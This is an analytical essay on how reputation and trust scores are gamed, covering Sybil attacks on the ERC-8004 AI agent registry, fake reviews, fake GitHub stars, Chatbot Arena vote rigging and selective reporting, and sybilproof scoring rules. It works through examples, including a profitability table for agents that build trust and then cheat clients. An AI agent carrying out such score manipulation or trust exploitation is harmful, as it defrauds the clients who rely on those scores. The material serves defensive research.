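The best evidence that people select tasks in this way comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere. After publication began, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors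 can see things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out, so they could still gain by avoiding difficult cases.

Another method is to be honest on small deals and cheat on large ones. Suppose an agent delivers 95 tasks worth $5 each but takes the money for five worth $5,000 each without delivering them. Its beta score is 0.94, although it has delivered less than 2% of what clients paid for. Weighting reports by transaction value, which Jøsang and Ismail allow for, would expose the cheating.

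In build-then-exploit, an agent behaves well until its score is valuable, then cheats while others still rely on the score. The agent has to change its behavior over time, whereas one that cheats on large deals can do so all along. The incentive to build and then exploit a score grows with the value of a good one.

### The formula

Some methods exploit a weakness in how the score is calculated, without false reports or bad work. One is splitting jobs into small tasks. Sharif's payment draft may allow another, because sixty successful payments earn an agent the full bonus. If tiny payments count, a principal could collect the bonus by paying a second account that it owns. Like many real attacks, this one combines two of the categories.

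| Attack | Link attacked | Trace in the score over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | Identity | None directly, though many new raters with little other history may appear together |
| Whitewashing | Identity | A low score stops changing, and a new account starts at the newcomer's score |
| Stolen or bought account | Identity | A long stable record, perhaps a pause, then different work or a sudden fall |
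| Ballot stuffing | Reports | A fast rise, often followed by a slow decline as honest reports come in |
| Bad-mouthing | Reports | A sudden fall with no change in the work, then a recovery |
| Bought ratings | Reports | A rise while the buying lasts and a decline afterwards |
| Traded ratings | Reports | The scores of a few agents rise together |
| Easy-task selection | Behaviour | None: the score is high and steady |
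| Honest on small deals, cheating on large | Behaviour | Small, scattered dips in a high score |
| Build-then-exploit | Behaviour | A rise or a long plateau, then a run of failures |
| Exploiting the formula | Formula | Depends on the weakness, for instance many reports from one client or a score that stops just above a threshold |

Most of these attacks are hard to count because a successful one looks like an honest record. Existing measurements mainly concern identities and reports, where public data sometimes show who rated whom. The most complete such data for AI agents come from a registry called ERC-8004.

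### The ERC-8004 registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and nobody can secretly edit. The standard, first published as a draft in August 2025, is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other without prior trust. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where transactions cost much less.

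The standard has three parts. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients under that number. A Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, but had no confirmed deployment on the three networks by mid-May 2026. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer also gets the feedback stored under its number.

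According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a feedback record contains the agent's number, the client's blockchain address, a numerical value, and tags for what the value measures. A link to a file with evidence is optional. The registry stores these records and can return their average, but leaves any more sophisticated scoring to others.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback event on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. The study, first published in June and since revised, covers 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. Most of the agents seem to be placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

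### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that the average must meet to be used as a trust score, and conclude that it meets none of them.

The first is that the values must measure the same thing on the same scale. The registry accepts almost any number by design, so that people can record ratings, response times or income. On Base, 764 records have values above 100, nearly all of them amounts of revenue. Another 957 records are vouchers where 1 means yes. An agent with a quality rating of 95 and one such voucher would have an average of 48. Users can restrict the average to a single tag, but this doesn't always help, because some reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for a scale of 0 to 5 and others for a scale of 0 to 100.

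The second condition is that a minority of false reports shouldn't be able to move the score arbitrarily. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker can bring the mean to any target τ with a single record of value

v = (n + 1)τ − n·m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. The contract (the program on the blockchain that runs the registry) allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so no realistic number of honest ratings protects an agent.

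An attacker rarely needs such extreme values. If an agent's only rating is 82, one more rating of 100 brings the average to 91. On all three networks, the median rated agent needs only one top rating to cross a threshold of 90. Few agents have enough ratings to dilute a new one. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's study of Ethereum posted on a research forum, found that about 95% of registered agents had no client feedback by 9 June 2026. Of the 1,652 that had some, 1,473 had feedback from only one client.

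Third, each report should reflect a real interaction, but the contract doesn't check this. At least 95% of the records on each network cite neither a payment nor a task. A reviewer might have used the agent and left out the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payment histories on Base, where many AI agents take payment in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, through a system called x402. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone this way. Reviewers who had never done so wrote 94.9% of the feedback. They could have paid in some other way or used a free service, so the lack of x402 payments doesn't prove that all of their feedback is false.

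The last condition is that manipulating the score should cost more than it can bring in. Filing a record costs only the network's transaction fee, a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median total received was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

That comparison is weaker than the ratio suggests. Money an agent has already received isn't what an attacker would gain from a higher score, and 70 cents gives an attacker little incentive. The traced payments also exclude those made through shared accounts, so the true totals may be higher. Future uses of these scores are more worrying. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that if an AI agent uses such a score directly to decide whether to pay, nothing in the reputation system limits how much the agent could lose.

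### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

The contract's only rule against false feedback is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate the agent. The owner can get around this by creating a new wallet (an account on the blockchain), putting a little money in it to pay the fee, and filing the feedback from there.

Xiong and colleagues used that small payment to group reviewers by looking up which account first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. Reviewers whose wallets trace back to the same first funder, directly or through a chain of wallets, count as one group. The researchers also linked wallets across networks if the same address funded them. They excluded funding that came from a contract rather than an ordinary account.

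| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

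On BSC, the suspicious reviewers are only 45 wallets (59.2% of all reviewers), but they wrote about 96% of the feedback. Discarding their ratings would leave almost nothing to calculate a score from.

### How far to believe the flags

A shared funder suggests, but doesn't prove, that one party controls several wallets. Xiong and colleagues don't report testing the rule on wallets whose owners they knew, so its error rate is unknown. People often get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and exchanges commonly send withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which the rule counts as funders. The rule could therefore group two strangers who use the same exchange. It would also group users whose first fees were paid by the same company. Following chains of wallets makes these errors worse, because one mistaken link can join two large groups.

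The rule can also miss real Sybil groups. In the study's clearest case of automation, an operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The main rule wouldn't have linked the 80 wallets because their money came through a contract. The researchers found the operator by tracing the funding transactions separately.

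Behaviour in the largest flagged groups supports the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day, which independent customers wouldn't do. On Base, about 41% of the rated agents have no link to a description file, so it's hard to see what service the reviewers could have been rating. Nearly all of those agents have flagged feedback.

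Of the 770 records on Base that cite a payment, the rule flags 713, or 92.6%, the same rate as for records that cite no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the payment field is worthless, because reviewers can put anything in it. But they also report that 669 records on Base give a payment number that matches a real payment, almost always into the escrow account of one agent marketplace. At least 612 flagged records must therefore cite a real payment. A principal may have paid itself through the marketplace to make its reviews look genuine, or copied the numbers from the public ledger. The reviewers may instead have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, in which case the rule is flagging honest people. The published data don't show which explanation is correct.

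Common control also doesn't establish a motive. If the flagged wallets were mostly promoting agents, removing their feedback should lower those agents' scores. It does on Ethereum, where the median score falls by 15.9 points among agents that offer a service and keep some other feedback. The flagged feedback there also concentrates on agents with a service, which fits promotion. On BSC, removing the flagged feedback raises the median score by about 10 points, because the largest group mostly gave scores of 70. For Base, two tables in the revised study give different increases, 9 points and 0.2 points. Some of the activity on BSC and Base could be software tests, automatic monitoring, or attempts to look busy in the hope of a reward for early users.

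The evidence for deliberate score-raising is strongest on Ethereum, where the flagged share of feedback is smallest. On BSC and Base, the study gives good reason to think that most ratings don't come from independent customers, so a client can't rely on them whatever the motive was. The exact percentages are less reliable. In the revised study, the share of rated agents on Base left with no valid feedback is 86.8% in one table and 89.4% in another.

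### What has changed in the standard

In the first draft of ERC-8004, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to give feedback on it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and required scores between 0 and 100. The contract that went live, which Xiong and colleagues measured, has neither restriction.

With the limit on scores, one hostile record could have lowered the average of the agent with 1,552 ratings by less than 0.1 point, instead of taking it to zero. The limit would have done little to protect agents with one rating, which are far more common. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from bad-mouthing an agent. But a principal can authorise its own false clients, and an agent could refuse to authorise a client that seemed likely to complain. The later draft states that Sybil attacks remain possible and that other people are expected to build systems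 that rate the reviewers.

The designers warn against averaging everyone's feedback, and the contract makes users choose whose feedback to count. But users have no good way to choose, because systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Some developers have added their own fixes, which help only the people who use them. One modified version of the registry forces scores into the range 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score instead of using the average.

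The standard still seems to have the same gaps as when the study appeared. In October 2026, *AgentValve* still calls it a proposed standard and repeats the finding that one record can lift the median agent over the threshold. Meanwhile, the registry has spread. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks on 3 August. Its total for BSC is 11,705 records, less than half of what Xiong and colleagues found there in May. Nobody can delete a record from the ledger, so the two teams evidently count differently, and comparing their totals wouldn't give a reliable growth rate.

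### Fake reviews on Amazon

Reviews on Amazon cost more to fake than ratings in ERC-8004, and it's clearer what the people involved are doing. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review, and got the money back from the seller. Because the purchase was real, the review looked like any other customer's.

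The researchers watched these groups in 2019 and 2020 and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. They then tracked each product's ratings, reviews and sales rank on Amazon. This evidence is unusually direct because they saw the sellers asking for reviews, rather than inferring the purchases from suspicious patterns.

Average ratings and the number of reviews rose while sellers were recruiting fake reviewers, but the effect was short-lived. The researchers used a temporary change in how Amazon policed reviews to test whether fake reviews caused extra sales, and concluded that the effect was large. Amazon eventually deleted around half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already benefited.

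Most buyers of fake reviews seem to have been selling poor products, which is the situation in which Frankel and Kartik's model predicts the most damage. After the buying stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. One possible defence of the practice is that it works like advertising, because a good new product needs a few reviews before anyone will try it. If that were the usual case, ratings should have held up.

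The study doesn't show what share of all Amazon products have fake reviews, because it started from sellers who were already recruiting reviewers. Its data are also six years old. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, but that count can't show how many got through.

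### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers publish software projects, and users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Many people treat the number of stars as a rough measure of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, by He, Yang and colleagues, searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for stars that looked bought. It flagged accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

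Activity of this kind increased sharply in 2024. In July of that year, roughly one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Most of the suspected stars went to short-lived projects that spread malicious software. The other projects included many in AI and cryptocurrency, which seem to have wanted the publicity. Fake stars attracted extra attention for less than two months and counted against a project after that.

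This study also infers control from patterns, so the word "suspected" in its title is justified. But it has a check that the ERC-8004 study lacks. When the researchers looked again later, about nine in ten of the flagged projects and over half of the flagged accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with around one in twenty in an ordinary sample. The check is imperfect because GitHub would remove malicious software whether or not its stars were fake.

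Stars are a weaker measure than the reports behind most trust scores, since someone can give one without having tried the software. But it's fairly clear that some people inflate star counts deliberately, because stars are openly sold and there's no innocent reason for hundreds of otherwise inactive accounts to star the same project on the same day.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model, and developers advertise high rankings.

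In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some large developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, with a typical random error of 10 points in each rating, the highest rating would have been about 20 points above the true value on average. A developer who publishes only that rating is exploiting the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing was open to every developer.

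Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version reached second place in April 2025, while the one Meta released to the public later ranked around thirtieth. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its announcement, but the public couldn't use the version that ranked second. The site's operators changed their rules afterwards.

Attackers can also move the ranking with false votes. The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They estimated that about a thousand votes would noticeably change a model's position. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) needed only hundreds. A given model appears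 in only about 1% of comparisons, so waiting for it is slow. But because the ratings are all connected, an attacker can also help a model by voting in comparisons between others.

Both teams ran their attacks on copies of the voting data, not on the live site, so their results show that the ranking was vulnerable but not that anyone has rigged it. The private testing did happen, but whether it counts as gaming depends on what developers thought the rules allowed.

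### Rating inflation without a culprit

Scores can also lose their meaning when nobody is trying to game them. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The average rating rose from about 3.7 stars out of five in 2007 to more than 4.8 in 2016. Ratings could have risen because freelancers improved or the bad ones left.

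To test this, the researchers looked for signs of satisfaction that didn't depend on stars. From 2013 the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that freelancers couldn't see. Public ratings kept rising while private ones didn't. Similar written comments also came with more stars than in earlier years. The researchers concluded that better work could explain only part of the increase in public ratings.

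Their explanation is that ratings rose mainly because employers don't like to harm freelancers. When most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating can keep someone from getting their next job, so an employer who was only fairly satisfied gives five. That raises the average and makes four stars look even worse to the next employer. Freelancers may add to the pressure by asking for top marks, but ratings can rise without dishonest freelancers or fake accounts.

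A Sybil filter would not stop this kind of drift, because every rater is real and acts alone. The private ratings seemed like a better answer because employers could be frank without hurting anyone, but these ratings also began to rise after the marketplace started showing their average to future employers.

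## Fake identities and the limits of any scoring rule

The Sybil filter that Xiong and colleagues ran on ERC-8004 works after the fact, and it may flag real customers. Another approach is to use a scoring formula under which owners gain nothing from fake identities, so nobody has to find them.

Keeping fake identities out altogether is harder. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, summarises John Douceur's result that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

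A scoring rule is sybilproof if no party can raise its score or rank by adding identities that it controls. The party may link these identities to one another however it likes, and it gains if any of them ends up with a higher score or rank than its original agent had. A party's rank can rise even when its score falls. In EigenTrust, for instance, all scores add up to 1, so adding many new accounts could lower everyone's score and still move their owner up the ranking.

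### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, leaving aside useless rules that give everyone the same score. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the nodes doesn't change anyone's reputation, so scores depend only on the pattern of reports.

The proof works by copying the network. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents and the attacker's agent ranks 700th. The attacker registers 1,000 new identities, one for each existing agent, and has them file the same reports about each other as the originals did. The network now consists of two identical halves. Swapping their names would change nothing, so a symmetric rule has to give each copy the same score as its original. The copy of the top agent therefore ties for first place, even though the attacker owns it and no honest client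 has ever dealt with it.

(If the rule divides a fixed total, every score halves, so the attacker's gain may be in rank only. A tie for first is still a big improvement on 700th.)

Adding up reports, averaging them and computing a beta score are all symmetric rules. At the fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, filing a copy of every feedback record on Base would cost only about $330, plus account setup. A real attacker would rarely bother, since a few false reports are usually enough, but the copy matters because it works against every symmetric rule.

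A rule can avoid the theorem only if it treats some node as special, for example by computing trust outward from the client who is asking. The copied network contains a fake client who trusts fake agents, but the real client's own dealings never lead to those agents.

### Trust as a flow

Maximum-flow trust treats every trust relationship as a pipe with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the client through all the pipes at once.

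Suppose a client trusts a broker with up to 10 units because of past dealings. The broker trusts an honest agent with 4 units, an attacker with 3, and the client with 3. The client's maximum flow is 10 to the broker, 4 to the honest agent and 3 to the attacker.

The attacker now creates fifty fake identities, and all fifty-one identities trust each other with 1,000 units. Every path from the client to any of them still runs through the broker's link of capacity 3, so the attacker's score stays at 3. In general, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the agent off from the client. The attacker can add links among its own identities, but it can't raise the capacity of the link that the broker controls.

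Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which a wider family of path-based rules is sybilproof. Roughly, lengthening a path or splitting it into parallel paths must never increase its value. Maximum flow meets both conditions because a path carries only as much as its lowest-capacity link, and 3 units split among fifty fake identities still total 3 units. A rule that gave a point for each separate path would fail because each fake identity could add another path.

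This only partly protects the attacker's competitors. Suppose the attacker scores 3 and a competitor scores 4, half of it directly from the broker and half through the attacker. If the attacker stops vouching for the competitor, the competitor drops to 2 and the attacker moves ahead without needing any fake identities.

### Is maximum flow really safe?

*Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) describes maximum-flow algorithms as prone to Sybil attacks, which seems to contradict Cheng and Friedman. In *MeritRank* (2022), Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse also list maximum flow as vulnerable, to what they call a parallel attack. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what the attacker gains.

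In the example, the ring as a whole can receive only 3 units. But if the client looks up each fake separately, each one scores 3, because every lookup counts the same link in full. Suppose the client gives a $100 advance to any agent that scores 3 or more. The attacker could collect 51 advances, or $5,100, without any of its identities scoring above 3.

A client can prevent this by subtracting what it has already risked from the link's capacity. Advogato, a website for free-software developers, took a similar approach by computing a single flow from a trusted starting point. Prost notes that this limits how many malicious identities the system can accept.

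The difference matters most in networks where a good score entitles an agent to other people's work. Seuken and Parkes (2011) showed that mechanisms with three particular properties can't prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks in such networks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proved that this result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit, and proposed minimal requirements for resisting these attacks. So anyone who calls a rule sybilproof needs to specify whether the attacker is after one high score or many usable ones.

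### The same ring under PageRank and EigenTrust

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, and EigenTrust also pass trust along links. Researchers often call them flow-based for this reason, but neither treats a link as a hard limit. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, write the calculation as

r′ = αAᵀr + (1 − α)p

Here r lists the current scores, A is the table of shares each agent gives to the others, and p sets where trust starts. At each step, a fraction α of trust moves along the links and the rest returns to the starting points. Standard PageRank gives every node an equal part of p, while EigenTrust gives all of p to the pre-trusted peers.

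This example uses the same four parties, with α = 0.8 and the client as the only pre-trusted peer. The client gives all its trust to the broker, who gives 0.3 of its trust to the client, 0.4 to the honest agent and 0.3 to the attacker. At first, the honest agent and the attacker give all their trust back to the client. The attacker then splits its trust among fifty fakes instead, and each fake gives all its trust back to the attacker.

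| | Maximum flow, before → after | EigenTrust, before → after | PageRank, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | not scored | 0.445 → 0.332 | 0.366 → 0.014 |
| Broker | 10 → 10 | 0.356 → 0.265 | 0.343 → 0.015 |
| Honest agent | 4 → 4 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.160 → 0.008 |
| Attacker | 3 → 3 | 0.085 → 0.177 | 0.132 → 0.432 |
| Fifty fakes together | 0 → 3 at most | 0 → 0.141 | 0 → 0.531 |

Under PageRank, the ring ends up with 96% of the network's trust because every identity gets an equal share of starting trust, 50 of the 54 identities are fake, and the fakes pass what they get to the attacker.

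Pre-trusted peers prevent this outcome because the fakes start with no trust. But the attacker still doubles its EigenTrust score and overtakes the honest agent, and it needs only one fake to do so. Without the ring, the attacker's trust goes to the client. The ring instead returns 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of that trust to the attacker after a round trip through a fake, then 64% of that, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … is 2.78, so the attacker can have up to 2.78 times as much trust as honest peers pass to it. Its score only doubles in the example because the honest peers end up with less trust to pass on.

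An operator can shrink this multiplier by sending more trust back to the pre-trusted peers. With α = 0.5 it is only 1.33, but half of all trust then goes to those peers at every step, and the scores show less about everyone else. The protection also assumes that the pre-trusted peers are honest and choose carefully whom to trust. If the attacker controls one of them, the attacker's ring receives starting trust directly. Prost therefore describes EigenTrust as not sybilproof, with its tolerance of Sybil identities bounded by its pre-trusted peers.

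### What honest agents lose

The link that limited the attacker would limit an excellent agent just as much. If only the broker knows an honest newcomer, and trusts it with 3 units, the newcomer scores 3 however well it works, until someone else vouches for it. A newcomer with no links scores zero. An operator could give all unknown agents a small positive score, but each fake identity would get one too.

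Stokkink and co-authors found an extreme version of this problem when they wrote axioms for a network where reputation starts at zero, rises with work done and falls with work received. A network that followed these axioms strictly would be attack-proof, but nobody could do any work in it. Real systems have to relax the axioms, for instance by giving some well-known identities credit for work at the start.

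The score also depends on who asks. Two clients with different business contacts will see different scores for the same agent, so a registry could not publish a single score, and a payment system could not compare one with a threshold for everyone. The registry could compute flows from a starting point it chose, but every client would then have to trust that choice.

Maximum flow also often fails to distinguish between good candidates. If a client has only 10 units of trust to send, every agent that can receive all 10 gets the same score. A test on payments between AI agents shows how much this matters.

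### A test with real payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, built a flow rule from 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total. They did the work at Circle, which issues the USDC used in most of these payments. The rule uses no reviews. It starts from the providers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay them, and rates the new providers that those other buyers use.

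A fake buyer can join this network only by paying one of the real buyer's known providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent provider's rating can't exceed the amount its owner has spent this way, no matter how many fake buyers the owner creates or how much money the owner moves between their own accounts.

The proof's two main assumptions are that the attacker owns no provider the buyer already uses and that no honest fellow customer has paid the fraudulent provider. A fraudster with some real customers could therefore have a higher rating than the bound allows. The cost estimate also slightly overstates the attacker's losses, because it treats money paid to honest providers as lost, even though the attacker gets a service for it and might have wanted that service anyway.

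Strict maximum flow produced ties for 78% of buyers, so the researchers also tried a looser version. In this version, a buyer's payment to a known provider can count several times if several other buyers link that provider to the new one. For example, suppose one buyer has paid a known provider $4, a second has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. The new provider's strict score is 4, because only $4 can leave the first buyer, while its looser score is 8. The attacker's spending still limits the looser score, but the buyer's own spending no longer does.

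They tested the rules on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time.

| Rule | Ranks the buyer's actual next provider first | Cost to rank first for all 813 buyers | Cost to reach the top 25 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of a provider's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Add up those customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
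| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Looser flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The looser flow rule predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers, and it costs 23 times as much to beat. That's a real improvement, and much better evidence than a proof alone. But although the $8,259 cost is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, an attacker can target just one of them. Ranking first for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs only $291, so a fraudster who expects to take more than that from this buyer would still profit.

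The 813 buyers are also a small share of the 136,646, because most of the others made no further payments in the test period or didn't try an established provider that was new to them. The test measures whether the rule predicted the next purchase, not whether the purchase was good. The rule gives no ratings to new buyers or to providers that no fellow customer has tried. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list.

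### Limiting the damage instead

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter caps the harm false ratings can do but doesn't make them useless. Each rater starts with very little influence on the prediction for a client. When the client then reports its experience, raters who improved the prediction gain influence and those who made it worse lose some. A dishonest rater can gain influence only by first improving predictions, so its net damage can't exceed the small amount of influence it started with.

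Suppose an operator wants to keep the combined damage from 1,000 fake raters below one unit. It can start each rater with an influence of 1/1,000. If a useful rating can at most double a rater's influence, an honest rater needs ten useful ratings before it counts fully. With a million fakes, it would need twenty. In the meantime, the system partly ignores genuine raters and permanently loses some of the information they provide.

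According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate research programme, Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender that withstands n false raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n of information from each genuine one. This loss grows slowly, only doubling when the number of fakes rises from a thousand to a million. But the method works only if the client eventually finds out the truth and reports it. A client who hires three agents a year would wait a long time to learn which raters to believe.

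*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a strong guarantee for a reputation system under very pessimistic assumptions. The 2014 version bounds the damage that each additional dishonest user can do, but Christiano warns there that the bounds are too loose to discourage Sybil attacks. A limit per identity gives little protection when identities cost almost nothing, because an attacker can create many of them.

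### MeritRank's three-way trade-off

Nasrulin and colleagues aim for Sybil tolerance, meaning that an attack may gain something, but only a limited amount. MeritRank reduces scores in three ways. Trust shrinks with each step away from the agent asking for the score, so a long chain of fakes earns little. Agents that the asker can reach only through a single go-between lose part of their score, which would affect all fifty fakes in the example. Reputation also fades over time, so an attacker can't rely on old gains forever.

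The second reduction catches honest people as well. A newcomer with one introduction sits behind a single go-between, exactly like a fake.

In the MeritRank paper, Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture that a reputation system can't be generalizable, Sybil-resistant and trustless (free of any party that everyone has to trust) all at once. RNWY, which itself computes trust scores for AI agents, calls this the Decentralized Reputation Trilemma in *AI Agent Trust Scores*, but presents it as a settled fact.

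The rules above fit it fairly well. Averages on ERC-8004 are open to everyone and need no trusted party, but they have almost no resistance to fake identities. EigenTrust gains some resistance by relying on pre-trusted peers. Maximum flow computed from each client's viewpoint needs no such peers, but it doesn't produce a common score.

Part of the conjecture follows from Cheng and Friedman's theorem if "generalizable" means that everyone can use the same score. With no trusted party and no special viewpoint, the rule can use only the pattern of reports, so it is symmetric and an attacker can copy the network. Outside information that is hard to copy, such as a checked passport, would break the symmetry, but someone has to check it. If "generalizable" means that one score works for many kinds of task, the theorem does not apply.

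### Claims made for AI agents

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) extends PageRank by giving each AI agent a list of numbers instead of a single score, so that it can have a high reputation in medicine and a low one in law. An interaction about medicine passes on mainly medical reputation, which should make it harder to turn praise for one skill into a reputation for another. The paper also claims that the total reputation of a cluster of fake identities is limited by its members' starting reputation and any outside signals about them, however many links they make among themselves.

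As written, this ceiling leaves out the trust that honest agents send into the cluster. With a single topic and no outside signals, TrustFlow's formula is the same as EigenTrust's, so the earlier ring example applies to it. That ring has no starting trust, so its ceiling would be zero, yet it ended up with 0.318 of the total trust. With TrustFlow's default α of 0.85, each unit of trust that enters from outside can add up to 5.7 units to the cluster's total. Each new fake agent can also raise the ceiling, because agents get starting reputation from their public content, which AI can write cheaply.

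Seliuchenko tested four attacks on a made-up network of 50 agents and reports that none changed search precision by more than four percentage points. Precision is the share of the top five search results that come from the right field. There were ten searches, so four points are two results out of fifty. A fake finance agent that reaches the top five in a finance search also counts as a correct result. Precision rose by two points when five finance agents formed a ring to praise each other, so the test can't show whether the ring gained.

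The paper gives more relevant evidence for one pair of malicious agents, which ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 despite making 148 calls to others. But trust in TrustFlow passes from the caller to the agent it calls, so calling popular agents mostly helps those agents. A better attacker would try to get popular agents to call it, perhaps by doing a few small jobs well. The attacks also involved no more than five agents each.

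RNWY makes a bolder claim about TraceRank, a 2025 algorithm that treats payments as endorsements. RNWY says Sybil attacks are "economically negligible" because new wallets start with almost no score. But the fakes in the EigenTrust example started with exactly zero and still doubled the attacker's score by sending its own trust back to it. A low starting score is worth having because it removes the reward for sheer numbers. Showing that attacks are unprofitable would also require comparing the cost of winning a few real endorsements with the value of the resulting score.

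Agent Veil Protocol advertises that *agentveil*, its software package for checking an AI agent's reputation before hiring it, blocks rings of fake agents with "multi-layer graph analysis". The package cites a 2026 paper by O. Boiko whose title argues for combining link analysis (the family that includes EigenTrust) with "flow-based gating". This could work, depending on how the system combines the two scores. If the flow score sets a hard limit on what an agent may do, the attacker in the example stays at 3 units however much its EigenTrust score grows, but if the system averages the scores, the ring still gains from raising its EigenTrust score.

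The package requires evidence for negative ratings but not for positive ones, so a ring whose members praise each other needs none. Its description reports no test of the blocking claim. A convincing test would hold the attacker's number of real links fixed, add fake identities a few at a time, and record the best score and rank that any of the attacker's identities reaches.

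## Building trust in order to exploit it

Limits on fake identities don't prevent build-then-exploit, which requires only one identity and an honestly earned score. A high score gives an agent a reason to behave, because it brings in work that the agent could lose by cheating. But it also makes cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more money to high-scoring agents.

### When cheating pays

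Build-then-exploit pays when

immediate gain > future income lost + cost of starting again + stake

The immediate gain is what the agent takes by cheating, minus what it would have earned honestly in the same time. The stake is money the agent has deposited and loses if the operator catches it cheating.

Suppose the marketplace agent from the earlier examples, with 98 successes and a score of 0.99, does one $5,000 task a week at a profit of $500. Its principal then starts taking payments and delivering nothing. If old evidence keeps its full weight, the agent's score stays above 0.90 until the tenth failure, so ten clients pay a total of $50,000. Honest work would have earned $5,000 in profit over those ten weeks, so the immediate gain is $45,000. The marketplace then closes the account. Whether the plan is profitable overall depends on what the principal can do next.

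| What the principal can do next | Future income lost | Cost of starting again | Net result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never return, after planning to stay three more years | $78,000 | none | −$33,000 |
| Open a new account and spend nine weeks on small jobs to pass 0.90 | $4,500 | $100 | +$40,400 |
| Open a new account and do the nine small jobs in a day | about $0 | $100 | +$44,900 |

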